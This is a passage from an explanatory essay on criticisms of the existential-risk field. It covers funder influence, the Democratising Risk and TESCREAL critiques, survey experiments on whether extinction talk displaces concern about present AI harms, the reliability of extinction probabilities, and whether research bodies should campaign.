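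Funders have tried several safeguards. In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which has no role in AI policy. This is a large sacrifice, because Coefficient expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. But the policy doesn't cover gifts from people who got rich at Anthropic. Astralis, a British and Swedish foundation, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees and says that none of its dozen or more donors dominates. The AI Safety Fund accepted money from AI companies, although one of its purposes was independent testing of AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to its $10 million, alongside Tallinn and several foundations, according to the Frontier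 Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Even a donor without shares can influence what grantees say. The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund said in 2026 that they did not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and the fund withdrew a grant to one researcher over public statements it found objectionable. The organisers also set up a panel of outside organisations to advise on disputed grants. One member, the Center for AI Safety, is also a grantee.

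### A narrow group with unusual values

Carla Cremer, then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built its moral views into the study of existential risk. Bostrom includes spreading through space and becoming more than human in humanity's potential. By the usual definition, a permanent decision to give those things up could count as an existential catastrophe, as extinction does, but someone who would be happy with a stable, modest civilisation on Earth may see no catastrophe in it.

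Cremer and Kemp thought this outlook was dangerous as well as unusual. If the future contains trillions of lives, almost any sacrifice today can seem justified. Bostrom, for example, has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop individuals from building weapons of mass destruction. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from why it would be bad, and to give the public a say in which risks are acceptable.

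Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. Some people who read drafts had urged them not to publish it. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether that fear was justified, but the concentration of money makes it understandable. Even if the fear is unfounded, researchers will notice the field's mistakes later than they should if senior people censor themselves.

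Few dispute that the group is narrow. In effective altruists' own 2020 survey, about 70 per cent of respondents were men and about three quarters were white. Berger's answer is that charity exists partly for causes that most voters don't support. He told Smith that philanthropy should take up these "non-majoritarian" causes when they have a strong ethical argument behind them. Coefficient's early grants on AI safety, for example, looked strange to most people at the time.

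That is a good defence of paying for research on a neglected danger. It is a weaker defence of measures that everyone would have to live with, such as a global ban on training large models. A donor who spends his own money on shrimp welfare imposes nothing on people who disagree, but a successful campaign for a ban would impose it on them too. Putting such questions to the public might not weaken the field, though, since most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute wanted superintelligence to be delayed.

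### The charge that the ideas descend from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, whose work the pause letter had cited, and Émile Torres made a harsher criticism in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They grouped seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced them to early twentieth-century eugenics. Their best historical evidence is the career of Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society a few years later. They argue that the eugenicists' ambition to perfect the human stock survives in the plan to build a superhuman intelligence, and that it still favours the same sort of people.

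In the 2002 paper that gave the field its main definition, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the existential risks, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. He thought genetic engineering would probably make the problem irrelevant. His 1996 email makes the passage harder to dismiss as an academic aside. Some in the field are still interested in enhancement. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million for human self-enhancement and empowerment, and Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI hope that smarter people will one day solve AI alignment.

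Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist long active in transhumanism, replied to the TESCREAL idea in 2023. They complained that it presents movements with different politics as something like a conspiracy, and leaves out left-wing transhumanists who want everyone to have access to new technology. There is also a moral difference between a state that sterilises people by force and a person who chooses a treatment for herself. That difference shrinks if people have to enhance themselves to find work, or if only the rich can afford to.

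Where an idea came from does not show whether it is true. An asteroid is just as dangerous if some of the people tracking it have objectionable views, and NTI, ALLFED and the B612 Foundation don't need transhumanism to justify their work. A Talking Points Memo columnist finds the language of existential risk bizarre but accepts that the risks may be real, and wants institutions answerable to the public to make the decisions. Gebru and Torres's history is more useful as a warning about judgement, because someone who measures human worth by intelligence may be a poor choice to decide whose future to protect.

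### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that warnings about extinction distract from harms such as biased software and disinformation, and help companies avoid regulation of what they already sell.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in three online survey experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, from the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which guards against choosing an analysis after seeing the data. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised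 its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. If reading a few such headlines made people less worried about immediate harms, as the critics feared, an experiment of this size should have detected it.

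The experiments measured what individuals felt just after reading a few headlines. Years of coverage might also have other effects. And while a person can worry about two things at once, ministers have limited time and parliaments can pass only a limited number of laws. The experiments therefore can't rule out that the British summit on AI safety in 2023 displaced one on discrimination or jobs.

Tallinn's fund tried to support work on fairness in 2025, but its fairness panel recommended only $1.8 million, less than the fund had planned, while the main panel recommended $15 million. Critics can fairly point to the gap, but work on present harms lost money only if the $15 million would otherwise have gone to it, and Tallinn would more likely have spent the money on another existential risk.

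### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which is useful when a forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

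It is nearly impossible, though, to establish a good record of forecasting very unlikely events. Two forecasters might assess 100 unrelated dangers, one giving each a 1 per cent chance of happening this century and the other 0.1 per cent. If the second is right, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them happens. If the first is right, the chance is still 37 per cent. A century without any of them would hardly settle which forecaster was better.

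A 2022 tournament showed how wide the disagreement is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. The two groups debated for months and were paid for good arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

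Toby Ord, who put the risk from AI at one in ten over the next century, defends using numbers. He presents his estimates as rough orders of magnitude, and points out that people can agree a risk is "small" without noticing that they disagree about how small. Governments also have to judge the size of a risk, because a minister who does nothing about it on the grounds that it is uncertain is in effect treating it as close to zero.

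How much the uncertainty matters depends on the price of the measure. At the value that US agencies put on a life, the survival of all Americans is worth at least $3.4 × 10¹⁵. A measure that halves the risk of extinction is then worth buying if the risk is greater than

cost / (0.5 × 3.4 × 10¹⁵)

If the measure costs $10 billion, the risk has to exceed about 6 in a million, and both groups in the tournament would approve. If it costs $10 trillion, as a long halt to AI development conceivably might, the risk has to exceed 0.6 per cent. The experts would still approve, but the superforecasters would not. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore does little to weaken the case for inspections, safety research and stored food, but it seriously weakens any case for a costly ban that relies on a probability.

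### Whether research bodies should campaign

Roger Pielke Jr., the critic of climate scenarios mentioned earlier, is also well known for arguing that research and campaigning should be kept apart. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he distinguishes experts who argue for one policy from those who set out the full range of options. He accepts both roles but objects to experts who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science, because politicians then learn to pick the experts who agree with them and research can no longer change anyone's mind.

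The conservation scientists Charlie Gardner and Claire Wordley took the opposite side in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in 2019. They wrote that scientists had published warnings about climate and wildlife for decades and that governments had mostly failed to act. They urged their colleagues to join non-violent civil disobedience, partly because people may doubt a warning when those who issue it carry on as normal. MIRI changed its mind in a similar way, but it gave up on its research as well as on the people who read it.

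Experiments suggest that campaigning damages scientists' credibility less than Pielke's side fears, as long as it is not partisan. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a statement by an invented climate scientist. Some versions only gave information, and others argued for a policy. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Partisanship is riskier. In a study of 4,260 Americans, Floyd Zhang told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. This made Trump supporters trust the journal much less, including on COVID-19, while Biden supporters' trust hardly rose.

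An organisation that mainly wants to change public opinion can probably campaign without much risk to its work. Campaigning is riskier for organisations that need access to both sides of a dispute. OpenAI let staff from Redwood and METR spend six days on its premises after the attack on Hugging Face. If the two organisations had been leading a campaign to close OpenAI down, it might have refused, and their report would have been easier to dismiss. But they can only report what they find, and somebody else has to persuade a government to act on it.
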